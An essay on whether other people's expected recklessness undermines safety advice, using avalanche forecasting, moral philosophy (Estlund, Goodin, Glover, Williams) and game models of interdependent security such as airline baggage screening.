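# Whether other people's expected recklessness defeats the case for safety advice

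## What people conclude from the prediction that others will be reckless

Safety advice is a recommendation to avoid or limit an action because of the harm it risks. Harbour masters can enforce their advice, but doctors and avalanche forecasters can only give it. People who hear such advice often reply that others will ignore it. This prediction may well be right, but people draw very different conclusions from it. Some conclude that the advice was never worth giving, some that they may ignore it too, and some that it will only hold back the careful. One could also conclude that the advice now matters more. Which of these conclusions follows, if any, is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain.

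Avalanche bulletins are a useful example because forecasters can seldom stop anyone from skiing, and one skier can trigger a slide that buries another. In November 2026, a storm dropped more than a foot of snow on parts of the Sierra Nevada. Local forecasters advised anyone who saw signs of unstable snow to avoid avalanche terrain and choose slopes of less than 30 degrees (Hernandez, 2026, *Skier Reports Avalanche, Self-Rescue In Tahoe Backcountry*). That same weekend, a skier set off a slide and got out unaided. In worse conditions, rated "High", the fourth of five levels on Parks Canada's *North American public avalanche danger scale*, forecasters recommend against all travel in avalanche terrain.

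For example, four parties might be at the same trailhead on a morning when the avalanche danger is High. They have all read the bulletin and want the first tracks down the same steep bowl, and each expects the other three to go regardless of what the forecasters wrote.

The other three matter because an avalanche can also hit people who did not trigger it. In February 2021, two groups were climbing in the same part of Millcreek Canyon, Utah, one above the other, and had neither seen nor spoken to each other that day. An avalanche completely buried six people and killed four of them. Someone in one of the groups probably triggered it, according to SnowBrains' *Full Report from the MillCreek Canyon, UT Avalanche That Killed 4 Skiers*, a repost of the avalanche centre's report, but the investigators could not determine who.

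How often should one party's slide hit another? Hagedorn (2019), in *Inter-Party Avalanche Involvements May Increase Quadratically With Party Density*, worked out an estimate from simple assumptions. Suppose there are n parties per square kilometre, each party sets off slides at a rate r₀, and a typical slide that day sweeps an area A. Each square kilometre then sees r₀n slides a day, and each slide strikes on average An other parties. Hits by one party on another therefore occur at the rate

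r₀ × A × n²

so twice as many parties means four times as many hits. Seen from inside a single party, the danger comes to r₀(1 + An), where r₀ stands for the party's own slides and r₀An for everyone else's. Once there is about one party per avalanche-sized area, other people are as dangerous to a skier as his own party is.

Hagedorn's model is crude because it spreads parties evenly over the terrain and leaves out any tendency to keep out of each other's way. He could estimate An for nine real incidents, and in six of them it was near 0.1, a value at which the formula makes other parties only a tenth as dangerous as one's own. But skiers bunch together. In the Slot, a popular gully at Snoqualmie Pass in Washington State, two parties are enough to bring the density above 250 per square kilometre.

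### Four conclusions from one prediction

The conclusions need names, because people slide from one to another in the middle of an argument:

- The futility claim: others will ignore the advice, so there is no point in giving it.
- The release claim: others will ignore the advice, so I am free to ignore it too.
- The selection claim: only careful people will follow the advice, so it shifts power or success to the careless and makes things worse.
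- The added-need claim: others will be reckless, so the advice matters more.

The claim that safety advice is futile comes mostly from advisers. A forecaster who has watched skiers drive past the warning sign all winter may wonder why she writes the bulletin at all. But the prediction that skiers will be reckless supports her conclusion only if she also assumes that either practically nobody will listen or the few who do will make no difference, and that the bulletin has no other use, such as showing rescuers where to expect trouble. If Hagedorn's formula is roughly right, a few listeners make a large difference. Under the formula, when the number of parties N is small, hits between parties grow in proportion to N(N − 1), which is 12 for four parties and 6 for three. So if one of four parties goes home, the expected number of hits between parties falls by half, even though the other three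 ignored the bulletin.

The person who receives the advice makes the release claim, and he has to add that his reason for following the advice depended on others following it too. Some advice does work this way. Keeping to the right is sensible only where other drivers do the same, and Hagedorn suggests similar customs for crowded ski runs, such as everyone treating a certain chute near Mount Baker as downhill only. Advice about weak snow is different, because the layer that may fail under a skier is no stronger when three other parties have decided to risk it. "Free" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the skier does no wrong by going or that he loses nothing by going, and an argument for one need not be an argument for the other.

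Both advisers and the people they advise make the selection claim, which is that safety advice holds careful people back and leaves the rewards to careless ones. If a careful party stays at home because of an avalanche bulletin, the fresh snow goes to whoever cares least about the bulletin. This is annoying for the careful party, but it doesn't show that the advice makes things worse. Showing that requires a prize for which careful and careless people compete, a careful competitor with a real chance of winning it, and a reason to think that the careless winner will do more harm with it. Getting the fresh snow doesn't enable careless people to do further harm, but winning a market, a public office or a weapon might, and people usually make the selection claim about prizes like these.

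Both the adviser and the person advised can also make the added-need claim. Hagedorn illustrates it with defensive routefinding, named by analogy with defensive driving. A skier who expects others to be careless above him travels on ridges, which slides often cannot reach, and does not stop for lunch at the bottom of a slope that someone might be about to ski. The claim assumes that the advice protects whoever follows it from other people's carelessness, or at least limits the damage. Staying off avalanche terrain does this very well because it removes both terms of r₀(1 + An), whereas skiing the slope with great care mainly reduces the first.

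The futility and selection claims are hard to combine, although people often make them together. The selection claim can be true only if the advice works on somebody. If nobody listens, the careful do not listen either, and nothing shifts to the careless.

The conflict between release and added need is sharper, since the same skier can draw both from the same prediction. If he expects the other three parties to go, he can conclude that he may as well ski the slope, because staying away will not keep it quiet. He can also conclude that he had better stay away, because a party above or beside him might bring the slope down. He cannot act on both conclusions, so he needs something other than the prediction to decide between them.

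The answer depends partly on the skier's best response, the choice that gives him the best expected result given what he expects the others to do. If they go, the danger rises and fresh snow becomes scarce, so he gives up more by waiting. Hagedorn observes that this can make people hurry to get the first tracks or to cross a slope before other parties make it more dangerous. But going first doesn't guarantee safety. At Rogers Pass in British Columbia in 2016, a party of two set out early to get ahead of the crowds. Other parties followed them up, and one began to ski before the pair were clear of the slope. The avalanche that followed caught both of them and left one with life-threatening injuries.

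### Reckless or merely negligent

Recklessness is going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk, whereas negligence is failing to notice the risk. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, makes much the same distinction: a reckless person "consciously disregards" a risk of which a negligent one "should be aware". Off-Piste Magazine's *Avalanche Accident* describes an accident that was due to negligence, if it was anyone's fault at all. A group of very experienced skiers set off a slab, and the debris hit a party lower down that had followed their track. The skiers had no idea that anyone was there. If the other parties at the trailhead will go because they have not noticed the danger, that is a reason to tell them about it in a bulletin. The claim that advice is futile depends on their already knowing the danger and going regardless. Even then, not all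 of them would be reckless, since some risks are a person's own to take. When a reader asked whether the Millcreek skiers should have been on that slope at all, the Utah Avalanche Center replied that everyone enters the backcountry with a personal level of risk tolerance. That is a fair answer about the risk to the skiers themselves, but not about the risk to the party below.

### Where the prediction comes from

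Most people who predict that others will go ahead rely on how people have behaved before, not on a study of those particular others. For example, WildSnow, a ski-touring site, lists "powder fever" among the standard traps. Skiers use the term for what happens when several groups want the same fresh snow. People who compete for something scarce take risks that they would otherwise refuse.

Taking the outside view means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases, which are called the reference class. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case itself, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gives the best-known illustration. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman belonged to a team writing a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of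 good progress, he asked everyone to write down how many months they still needed for a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to think of other teams at the same stage and say how long they had taken.

After a long silence, the expert said that about 40 per cent of those teams had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. When asked whether anything made the present team better than those, he said it was, if anything, slightly below average.

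*Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman's later account, adds that the expert, Seymour Fox, had submitted his own estimate a few minutes earlier, and it was as hopeful as everyone else's. Fox knew the history of the other teams, but until Kahneman asked, it had not occurred to him that this history was relevant to his own team. The team discussed it for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took another eight years to finish, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used it.

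Kahneman himself calls the close fit of Fox's figures a fluke, so it should not be relied on heavily. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that a forecaster should start there and adjust for what is special about the case. Kahneman and Lovallo found throughout the research on decisions that people tend to treat their current problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

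Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a mailing list about who decides which reference class is well chosen. They were discussing when artificial intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky held that the outside view worked for the curriculum team because the reference class was obvious, but that someone who has to invent a class, with an answer already in mind, will pick one that gives that answer. Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it.

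Yudkowsky's worry applies to a skier at the trailhead. The skier predicts what the other parties will do by classing them as people who want fresh snow after a storm. He is likely to put himself in a more flattering class, such as people who read the bulletin and know what they are doing. But the other three parties have read the bulletin too, and he also wants fresh snow, so he belongs in the first class with them.

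### True, worth giving, worth following

The curriculum story also helps separate three questions that "what's the point?" tends to confuse: whether Fox's warning was true, whether it was worth giving, and whether the team should have acted on it. Kahneman thinks they should have quit that day. They didn't, but that is no evidence against the warning. If anything affects whether it was worth giving, it is how likely the team was to listen, which Fox could not have known beforehand.

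A recommendation is neither true nor false, but it rests on a claim about harm that can be true, in this case that a skier is very likely to set off a slide on that slope. Whether other skiers follow the advice does not affect the strength of the snow, though it does affect how many people will be standing underneath. The forecaster has to think about all her readers together when she decides whether to publish the bulletin, while a reader deciding whether to stay off the slope has to think about his own party and anyone below them. The right answers to these two questions can differ. A trained rescue team may have good reason to go onto a slope that the forecaster is right to warn everyone else away from, and a true warning may do no good at a trailhead where nobody reads it.

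The futility and selection claims are mainly about whether to give the advice, and the release claim is about whether to follow it. None of them is a reason to think the slope is safe.

### Two uses of the argument

In April 2016, by Hagedorn's account, two pairs of skiers met above Grandfather Couloir, a dangerous gully near Telluride, Colorado, with a middle stretch that skiers can pass only by rope. They saw that one pair could endanger the other, so they agreed that one would ski and rope down first while the other waited at the top for a phone call. The second pair waited about 45 minutes and tried calling once. By then the snow was warming and at least one more group was about to arrive. They set off without getting the call. Their skis released a small slide of loose snow, which struck and injured the first pair while they were still on the rope. Hagedorn lists the new group's approach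 among the things that prompted the second pair to go. He does not say what they expected that group to do, so one can only guess whether they feared losing their turn or having somebody above them.

The other use comes from technology. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019), an ethicist and not the Hagedorn of the avalanche model, discusses whether researchers should hold back work that others could easily misuse, such as software for producing fake video. He reports and rejects a popular reply to such proposals: "if we do not do research on X or develop X, someone else will". The reply could be a futility claim about the restriction or a release claim on behalf of the researchers, and people who use it seldom say which. A small addition makes it a selection claim. For example, according to an essay in Time, some AI developers fear that if they hold back, "someone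 less responsible" will go ahead.

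## Moral arguments: does other people's non-compliance excuse you?

The researcher who says that someone else will do the work anyway and the skier who says that the other parties are going anyway both want to be let off. In its moral sense, the release claim runs as follows:

1. The others will not follow the advice.
2. If the others will not follow it, I do no wrong by ignoring it.
3. Therefore, I do no wrong by ignoring it.

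The argument is valid and its first premise is often true, so whether it succeeds depends on the second. The second premise is false as a general rule, since driving drunk is wrong even if every other driver on the road is drunk. Advice seldom creates a duty by itself. If the skier does wrong by going, it is because he puts people lower down at risk without good reason, and those people are still on the slope whatever the other parties do.

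But people who rely on the second premise usually mean something narrower. They may think that nobody can demand what people are not going to do, that a joint effort ends once one side withdraws, that the harm will happen whoever causes it, or that it is unfair to be the only one who makes a sacrifice. These views need separate answers, and one of them is partly right.

### What people cannot do and what they will not do

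Philosophers often suppose that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, David Estlund (2011) argues against extending this principle to things people merely won't do. He responds to the complaint that some theories of justice must be false because people are by nature too selfish to live up to them. He grants the selfishness for the sake of argument and asks why it should count against those theories.

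A lot depends on what "can" means. Estlund holds that a person can do something if and only if she would usually succeed if she tried and didn't give up. A man may care so little about his neighbour that he will certainly never try to help her, but he can still help her, because he would succeed if he tried. By the same test, a skier who has never turned back from fresh snow can turn back.

Estlund argues that selfishness does not cancel a duty. He imagines Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road and pleads that he cannot bring himself to take it to the dump. Bill has no phobia or compulsion; he is just very selfish. Nobody would conclude that he may go on dumping it. Now suppose that Nina makes the same plea, then Kim, and so on through the whole human race. Each of them gets the same answer as Bill because each has the same case. Estlund sums this up as "typicality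 adds nothing". If it did, he argues, a natural human tendency to cruelty would show that people have no duty to be less cruel.

David Wiens challenged the claim that people can do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, defended it. Nicholas Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails, though in a way that gives Estlund the materials for a different objection. But this dispute is about whether a person's own lack of will can cancel her duty. The skier who makes the release claim is instead saying that other people won't stay at home, and he would need a further argument to show that their lack of will releases him.

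He might do better to claim an excuse, which reduces a person's blame without making the act right. Estlund imagines someone who could save lives only by walking across a high glass bridge, but is too frightened of heights to do it. Her fear may make her less to blame, but she still had a duty to cross. Her excuse would be much weaker if she could bring herself to cross to save a cat. A skier swept along by three eager parties may have some excuse of this kind. Even then, his excuse is the pressure he was under, and it would excuse him just as much if nobody else had ever felt it.

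### When everyone points at everyone else

What Bill ought to do with his rubbish doesn't depend on what Nina does with hers, but many duties do depend on what other people do. For example, several people may have a duty to do something together that will fail unless each of them does their part. In *Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (2012) asks whether the others' unwillingness could excuse you in such cases, even though your own obviously could not.

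Goodin denies that people can be excused by each other's unwillingness to act. Suppose two hospital porters ought to move a patient from a bed to a trolley. The job takes two people, and neither porter feels like doing it. If one porter's unwillingness were enough to excuse the other, both would have an excuse and the patient would stay where he is, although they could have moved him in a minute.

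His remedy is that another person's unwillingness excuses you only if you are genuinely willing to do your part should they do theirs. If neither porter is willing, neither has this excuse, so both are at fault. If only one is willing, only he is excused. If both are willing, they move the patient and neither needs an excuse.

People can easily claim to be willing when nobody will ask them to act on it, so the word "genuinely" matters. The skier at the trailhead can test himself by asking whether he would go home if the other three parties did. He might well be even keener to ski, because he would have a bowl of untouched snow to himself. If so, their recklessness is not why he is going, and he cannot use it as his excuse.

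Even a skier who passes the test can seldom use Goodin's excuse. It applies only when everyone's part is necessary, but one party can usually do some good by staying off a slope alone. If Hagedorn's formula for collisions between parties and other people's avalanches is roughly right, one party out of four does a lot of good by going home, whatever the rest decide.

### The patient who needs two lifters

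The example of the porters is also the best case for the release claim. Suppose the patient is so heavy that anyone who tries to lift him alone will drop him. If the second porter refuses to help, the first should certainly not lift, even though the two of them ought to have lifted the patient together. So other people's non-compliance can change what a person ought to do.

The porter's duty to lift with his colleague may seem to contradict his duty not to lift. Estlund argues that such duties are consistent, using an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought not to accept. Other philosophers insist that he ought to, because he could write the review. Estlund takes no side on this, but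 he argues that it is consistent to say both that the professor ought to accept and write and that he ought not to accept, because a duty to do two things together does not entail a duty to do one without the other. Similarly, it is good to have steak and steak sauce, but it may not be good to have the sauce without the steak.

The professor's case gives the release claim weak support, because he predicts his own failure, which he could prevent. The porter's case supports the claim better, because he cannot make his colleague lift.

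Estlund uses this structure to separate two questions about institutions. Joseph Carens, a political theorist, described a market in which everyone works to earn as much as possible before tax, even though the state then divides all income equally. If people will not work hard on those terms, introducing the scheme would be a disaster and nobody should propose it. It could still be true that people ought to introduce it and work hard. In Estlund's terms, an institutional principle states what people ought to build and comply with, while an institutional proposal recommends building it. Predictions of non-compliance can be a reason to reject the proposal, but they do not show that the principle is false. Estlund (2020) says in *Precis of Utopophobia* that a standard of justice may be true even if there is little or no chance that any society will meet it.

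The second porter's refusal to help rules out one way of moving the patient, but the reasons for moving him remain. The first porter should therefore stay within reach, tell his colleague that he will lift as soon as the other man does, and meanwhile look for a third person or a hoist. If he goes to lunch instead, he loses Goodin's excuse, because he is no longer ready to play his part.

Saying that you are willing is important too. Two porters may both be willing to help move a patient while each takes the other's silence for a refusal. Both then wait and nobody moves the patient, though either porter could have cleared up the misunderstanding with one sentence.

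His colleague's refusal leaves the first porter with a duty not to lift alone and a duty to stand ready. The release claim was supposed to show that he is free to do as he likes, but it would be odd to describe someone with these duties that way.

Most safety advice does not resemble the heavy patient, because it tells people to hold back, and holding back alone seldom injures anyone. But there are exceptions. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, mentions a state in a balance of terror, where each side's weapons deter the other. If it alone disarms, it may be destroyed. Such a state may have good reason to keep its weapons for now, but not to stop offering to disarm together with the others. And if it would keep its weapons even after everyone else had given theirs up, the others' refusal to disarm does not excuse it.

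### "If I don't, someone else will"

Glover is mainly interested in people who do harm and say that it would have happened without them. His leading example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover observes that this defence would cover almost anything, because there is always somebody willing to be a hired killer or a police torturer.

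Glover distinguishes the claim that my act makes hardly any difference from the claim that it makes none. Suppose that during a power shortage I leave a heater on, and everyone's blackout lasts a hundredth of a second longer, which nobody could notice. Glover uses a story to argue that such an effect can still count as harm. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they return, now uneasy about harming anyone, and each bandit takes just one bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed anybody, because no villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers have again lost their entire lunch.

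Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his fraction of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. If a hundred acts like mine cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. He thinks that people who know no philosophy grasp this easily, and recalls an anti-litter poster showing many falling scraps of paper, each with a speech bubble saying that it will make no difference by itself. The principle does not apply where there is a sharp line between two outcomes, as in an election. If a candidate has already won by a thousand votes, one more vote does not change the result.

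Most hazards that safety advice covers are more like the beans than the election. A fourth party on a slope adds its own chance of setting off a slide to those of the other three. The skier who says "they will go anyway" may feel he is making the weapons scientist's argument, but that argument depends on someone else acting in his place, and the other parties will be on the slope as well as him.

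Bernard Williams's chemist George is a real case of replacement. He appears in Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against*, a debate about whether people should always do whatever has the best results overall. In the University of Notre Dame's version, *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, George has just taken his doctorate, his health is poor, and his wife's job puts a great strain on a household with small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

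A little algebra shows what is peculiar about George. Let H be the harm that he would do in the job, p the probability that someone else takes it if he refuses, and H′ the harm that this other person would do. Leaving everything else aside, the harm that George prevents by refusing is

H − pH′

The weapons scientist assumes that p is 1 and that H′ equals H, so the answer is zero. In George's case p is again 1, but H′ is larger than H, so his refusal makes things worse. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* quotes Williams's statement of the utilitarian verdict that George should accept the job. This verdict also differs from the release claim, because if it is right, George has to take the job whether he wants it or not.

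Williams rejects this reasoning. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) lists two objections. The first is that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what other people do. On this view, if George turns down the job, the weapons are the responsibility of the zealous chemist who develops them, not of George. The second is that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep his integrity. Glover reports Williams as holding that our moral feelings are part of who we are, and that someone who weighs them as merely unpleasant experiences has lost his sense of himself.

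Glover is not persuaded by Williams's position, which he connects with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Somebody who lives by that principle avoids taking part in wrongdoing, but other people probably suffer as a result. Glover recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners try to hold on, she kicks them off, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover says we may admire the character of a person who refuses and still think that he decided wrongly.

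I don't need to be told the answer about George to see that his case is unusual.

Williams stipulates that the other man is available, certain to accept and more zealous. People who say "someone else will" in real life have to guess at all three, and they usually guess in their own favour. If the replacement is 90 per cent certain to step in and would do 80 per cent as much harm, refusing prevents an expected 28 per cent of the harm (H − pH′ = 0.28H).

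In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the notes of a course for Cambridge students, Maurice Chiodo (2026) gives reasons to expect such gaps in technical work. Few people have the training, and a new team may struggle to take over a half-built tool without anyone from the old team to explain it. Even a competent replacement takes time to find. Delaying a project can be as good as preventing it if a weapon is useful only for a certain period, or if new managers who don't want the project are about to arrive.

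Chiodo also makes a weaker, logical argument. He notes that "if you don't do it, someone else will" is equivalent to "if no one else does it, you will", which he finds absurd. The equivalence exposes the hidden assumption that somebody is bound to do the job, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false, and for a well-paid post with many applicants it may be true. Chiodo's more modest suggestion, that people should say "someone else *might*", is better.

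Glover also considers the side effects of the choice. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work. If he takes it, colleagues who respect him may think better of that kind of research, and he will look like a hypocrite if he campaigns against it. If he plans to work as slowly as he can without being fired, he will have to keep up a deception for years, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admits that these considerations aren't always decisive. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might be justified in accepting. The replacement argument can therefore succeed, but showing that it does requires a full account of the consequences.

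### Reasoning that helps to make itself true

Suppose ten chemists could fill the post. Each would prefer that nobody did, but decides to accept if asked because one of the other nine otherwise would. Each is right about the others, but only because they reason the same way. If all ten dropped the argument, nobody would take the job. The chemists cannot treat their prediction like a forecast of rain, because their own reasoning makes it accurate. Their reasoning is circular in the same way as that of Goodin's two unwilling porters.

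A single chemist may reply that he controls only one decision out of ten. Asking him what would happen if everyone did the same won't help. Glover reports an argument by David Lyons that this question, properly put, has the same answer as the question about one person's act. The description of the chemist's act has to include the fact that somebody else would otherwise take the job, and if everyone accepts under that description, things are no worse than if he alone does.

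The better reply is that his decision may affect the other nine. Glover calls such effects spirals when they repeat. For example, as people abandon a currency, confidence in it falls and more people abandon it. A scientist who accepts the weapons job and explains that someone else would have taken it gives his colleagues both an example and an excuse, which raises p for the next person who has to decide.

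This objection is strongest when others are watching and undecided, but it has no force when they would go ahead regardless or will never hear what the chemist did. Glover concedes that nobody can say exactly where a spiral begins or how fast it will go. How readily carelessness spreads is a question for experiments. Whether the chemist can predict himself any better than he can predict the other nine is a separate question.

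Chiodo advises working on p beforehand. Colleagues can agree on what they will not build, or agree that none of them will do the work if one of them objects. He warns that organising is unlikely to achieve much if it starts only when things are already going wrong. Such an agreement gives each person some assurance that he will not be refusing alone, which is also what the willing porter was looking for.

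### Doing more than a fair share

The remaining argument for the release claim is about fairness. Suppose ten skiers come upon an avalanche that has buried ten people, and each skier has time to dig out two. If all ten helped, each would need to dig out only one, but five ski away. Must the five who stay each dig out a second person?

Liam Murphy argues that when others don't comply, people must still do the share that would be theirs if everyone did, but no more, because it would be unfair to make them bear the costs of other people's failings. David Miller argues that the main responsibility stays with those who defaulted. According to Zofia Stemplowska, Miller holds that there is no enforceable duty to exceed one's fair share, though there is still a humanitarian obligation to do more. She defends what she calls the responsive view, on which people have an enforceable duty to do their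 share and, under certain conditions, to take up the slack. She and Miller have both applied their views to cases where some states take in fewer refugees than they should.

The blog post *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects to Murphy's argument. It may be unfair for the five who stay to suffer for the failings of the five who left, but the people under the snow are suffering for the same failings and stand to lose much more.

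Aaron Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts the complaint about unfairness but denies that it cancels the duty. The five who stay must dig again, and the five who left have wronged both the people under the snow and the diggers. Finley calls the wrong to the diggers "burden dumping". This seems right. The diggers' grievance is real, but it is against the skiers who left, and the people buried have done nothing to deserve suffering for it. Another worry is that people will shirk more readily if they know that others must cover for them. Naima Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, treats slack-taking as a game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way first.

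The outcome of this dispute hardly matters to the release claim. Murphy and Miller deny that the five who stay must dig out a second person, but neither says that the five may leave the first. A skier who keeps off a dangerous slope is normally doing his own share, not making up for someone else's failure to do theirs.

A firm could appeal to Murphy's objection to extra burdens, since caution can cost more when others are careless. A firm that delays a product for a safety test loses little if its rivals delay theirs too, but it may lose its customers if they don't. It could say that its fair share was the smaller loss and that the rest is slack left by its rivals. But Murphy's principle is about beneficence, the duty to help people, and a firm that skips the test is exposing its customers to a risk, which is more than declining to help them. If careless rivals have made caution expensive,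 the firm has a complaint against them and perhaps a good case for regulation. The customers did not cause the extra cost, and it is hard to see why they should be put at risk because of it.

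## Game models: when careless others change the best choice

In its self-interested sense, the release claim is only that a firm or a skier loses nothing by going ahead when the others are going ahead too. This is a claim about best responses, so we can test it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Whether it holds depends mostly on the precaution. Other people's carelessness makes some precautions less valuable and others more valuable, and quite often it doesn't change what a sensible person should do.

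### A precaution that stops only one's own bombs

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) uses airline baggage as its main example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from another airline's flight. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the plane. Nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London.

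Suppose there are two identical airlines, each of which decides whether to screen without knowing what the other will do. Screening costs c. An airline that doesn't screen has a chance p of loading a bomb that destroys one of its own planes, and a chance q of loading one that it passes on to the other airline. The loss is L, and a second bomb adds nothing to it. For illustration, let L = 1,000, p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and c = 150. These risks are absurdly high for aviation, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The expected cost to one airline is then:

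| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | c = 150 | c + qL = 450 |
| It doesn't screen | pL = 200 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 440 |

The factor (1 − p) appears because the other airline's bomb adds to the loss only if the airline's own bomb has not already caused it.

If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of pL = 200, so it is worth its cost of 150. If the other airline doesn't screen, screening reduces the expected loss only from 440 to 300. That reduction is 140, or p(1 − q)L in general, which is less than the cost. Screening is worth less in this case because a plane it saves from one bomb may still be destroyed by another.

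The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In one, both airlines screen and pay 150 each. In the other, neither screens and each expects to lose 440. Both airlines prefer the first, but an airline that is certain the other won't screen saves 10 by not screening either. Games like this, where everyone prefers the same equilibrium but nobody wants to do their part alone, are called coordination games. The release claim, in its self-interested sense, is strongest in these games.

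Let k be the chance that the other airline screens. Screening then costs 150 + 300(1 − k) on average, and not screening costs 200 + 240(1 − k), so screening is cheaper whenever k is more than one in six. An airline should therefore screen even if it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that its rival will follow the advice. The premise that most people will ignore the advice is too weak to support the release claim, even in this model.

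The futility claim also overlooks that advice can change what each airline expects the other to do. An adviser only has to raise each airline's estimate of the chance that the other will screen above one in six, even if neither becomes certain. Conversely, a respected expert who announces that nobody will screen may make his prediction come true by lowering those estimates.

If screening costs 120 instead of 150, the price is below both thresholds, 200 and 140, so screening is the airline's best response whether its rival is careful or careless. The airline should therefore screen even if it correctly predicts that its rival will be reckless.

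### How often the prediction matters

The other airline's carelessness changes the best choice only if c lies between p(1 − q)L and pL. The gap between these thresholds is pqL, a fraction q of the upper one. In the example the gap is wide because q is 0.3. If q were one in a thousand, the thresholds would be 199.80 and 200, and the prediction would matter only to an airline whose costs fell between them. Other people's carelessness reduces the value of this kind of precaution only in proportion to the chance that they will ruin you anyway.

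This chance can be high when many others are careless. Kunreuther and Heal compare airlines with computers on a network. A bomb can explode only once, so having more airlines spreads the same bad bags over more planes, whereas a virus can infect every machine it reaches. With p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, an airline among ten should still pay up to 180.9 for screening when none of the others screen, but the owner of one of ten computers should pay at most about 77 for protection when the others are unprotected. As the number of unprotected computers grows without limit, the amount worth paying falls toward zero. The owner of one machine on a huge, badly run network may therefore have a good reason not to protect it, at least as far as his own interests go.

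The result also depends on the assumption that a second disaster adds no further loss. If losses added up, screening would be worth 200 whatever the other airline did. Bankruptcy and death fit the assumption well because they happen only once, but a series of moderate losses does not.

Even in the gap between the thresholds, "I lose nothing by skipping screening" is a poor guide to what an airline should do. When the other airline doesn't screen, skipping it too saves the first airline 10 but raises the other's expected loss by 240, from 200 to 440. The other airline's passengers can object to that, even if the airline itself, being careless too, perhaps can't object very strongly.

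Both airlines prefer the good equilibrium, so a small push may be enough to get them there. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, a fine of just over 10 would make screening the best choice whatever the other airline did. An industry association could also require its members to screen, or airlines that screen could announce that they will refuse bags from those that don't. Once everyone is careful, nobody has a reason to stop, a point Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* makes about an apartment house where every flat has a sprinkler system.

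One reliable participant can have the same effect as a fine. Suppose that screening costs one airline 120 and the other 150. The first will screen whatever the other does, and the second, if it knows the first one's costs, will screen as well. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) work out when such differences tip a whole group from one equilibrium to another. A few people who follow safety advice whatever others do can therefore lead many more to follow it.

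### When carelessness always pays, and when it makes others careful

If screening instead costs 250, two airlines that both screen are much better off than two that don't, who lose 440 each. But an airline that doesn't screen loses 200 rather than 250 if the other screens, and 440 rather than 550 if the other doesn't. Each airline therefore does better by not screening, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had both screened. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in this example it arises at any screening cost between 200 and 440.

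People who say "they'll all do it anyway" often seem to think that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. But in that game, carelessness is each player's best choice even if everyone else is careful, so predicting that others will be careless doesn't change the best choice. An airline in this position that blames its rival fails Goodin's test of genuine willingness.

Reassurance is useless in this case, because an airline has no selfish reason to screen even when it is certain that its rival will. The fine now has to exceed 110. Making each airline pay for the damage it does to others would also work, since Kunreuther and Heal calculate that an airline with this liability would screen whenever screening costs less than (p + q)L, which is 500 here. They add that tracing the damage can be slow and expensive. After Lockerbie, investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag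 had held the bomb.

Some games have mixed incentives. In the laboratory race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development earns more in every round whatever the other company does, but it builds up a risk that the winner will suffer a large loss at the end.

The airline model gives the opposite result if the precaution also stops other people's bombs. Kunreuther and Heal mention that El Al screened transferred bags, unlike other airlines at the time. Suppose that screening every bag costs 300. This prevents an expected loss of 200 if the other airline is careful and 440 if it is careless, so screening is worth the money only if the other airline is expected to be careless.

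Vaccination is similar. If everyone else has had the vaccine and the disease spreads only from person to person, one more vaccination protects nobody. If most people refuse it, anyone who wants to stay healthy has more reason to get it. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that, with a fully effective vaccine, even identical people will make different choices, with some getting vaccinated because others haven't. Defensive driving also fits this pattern, since leaving a long gap to the next car is most useful on a road full of bad drivers.

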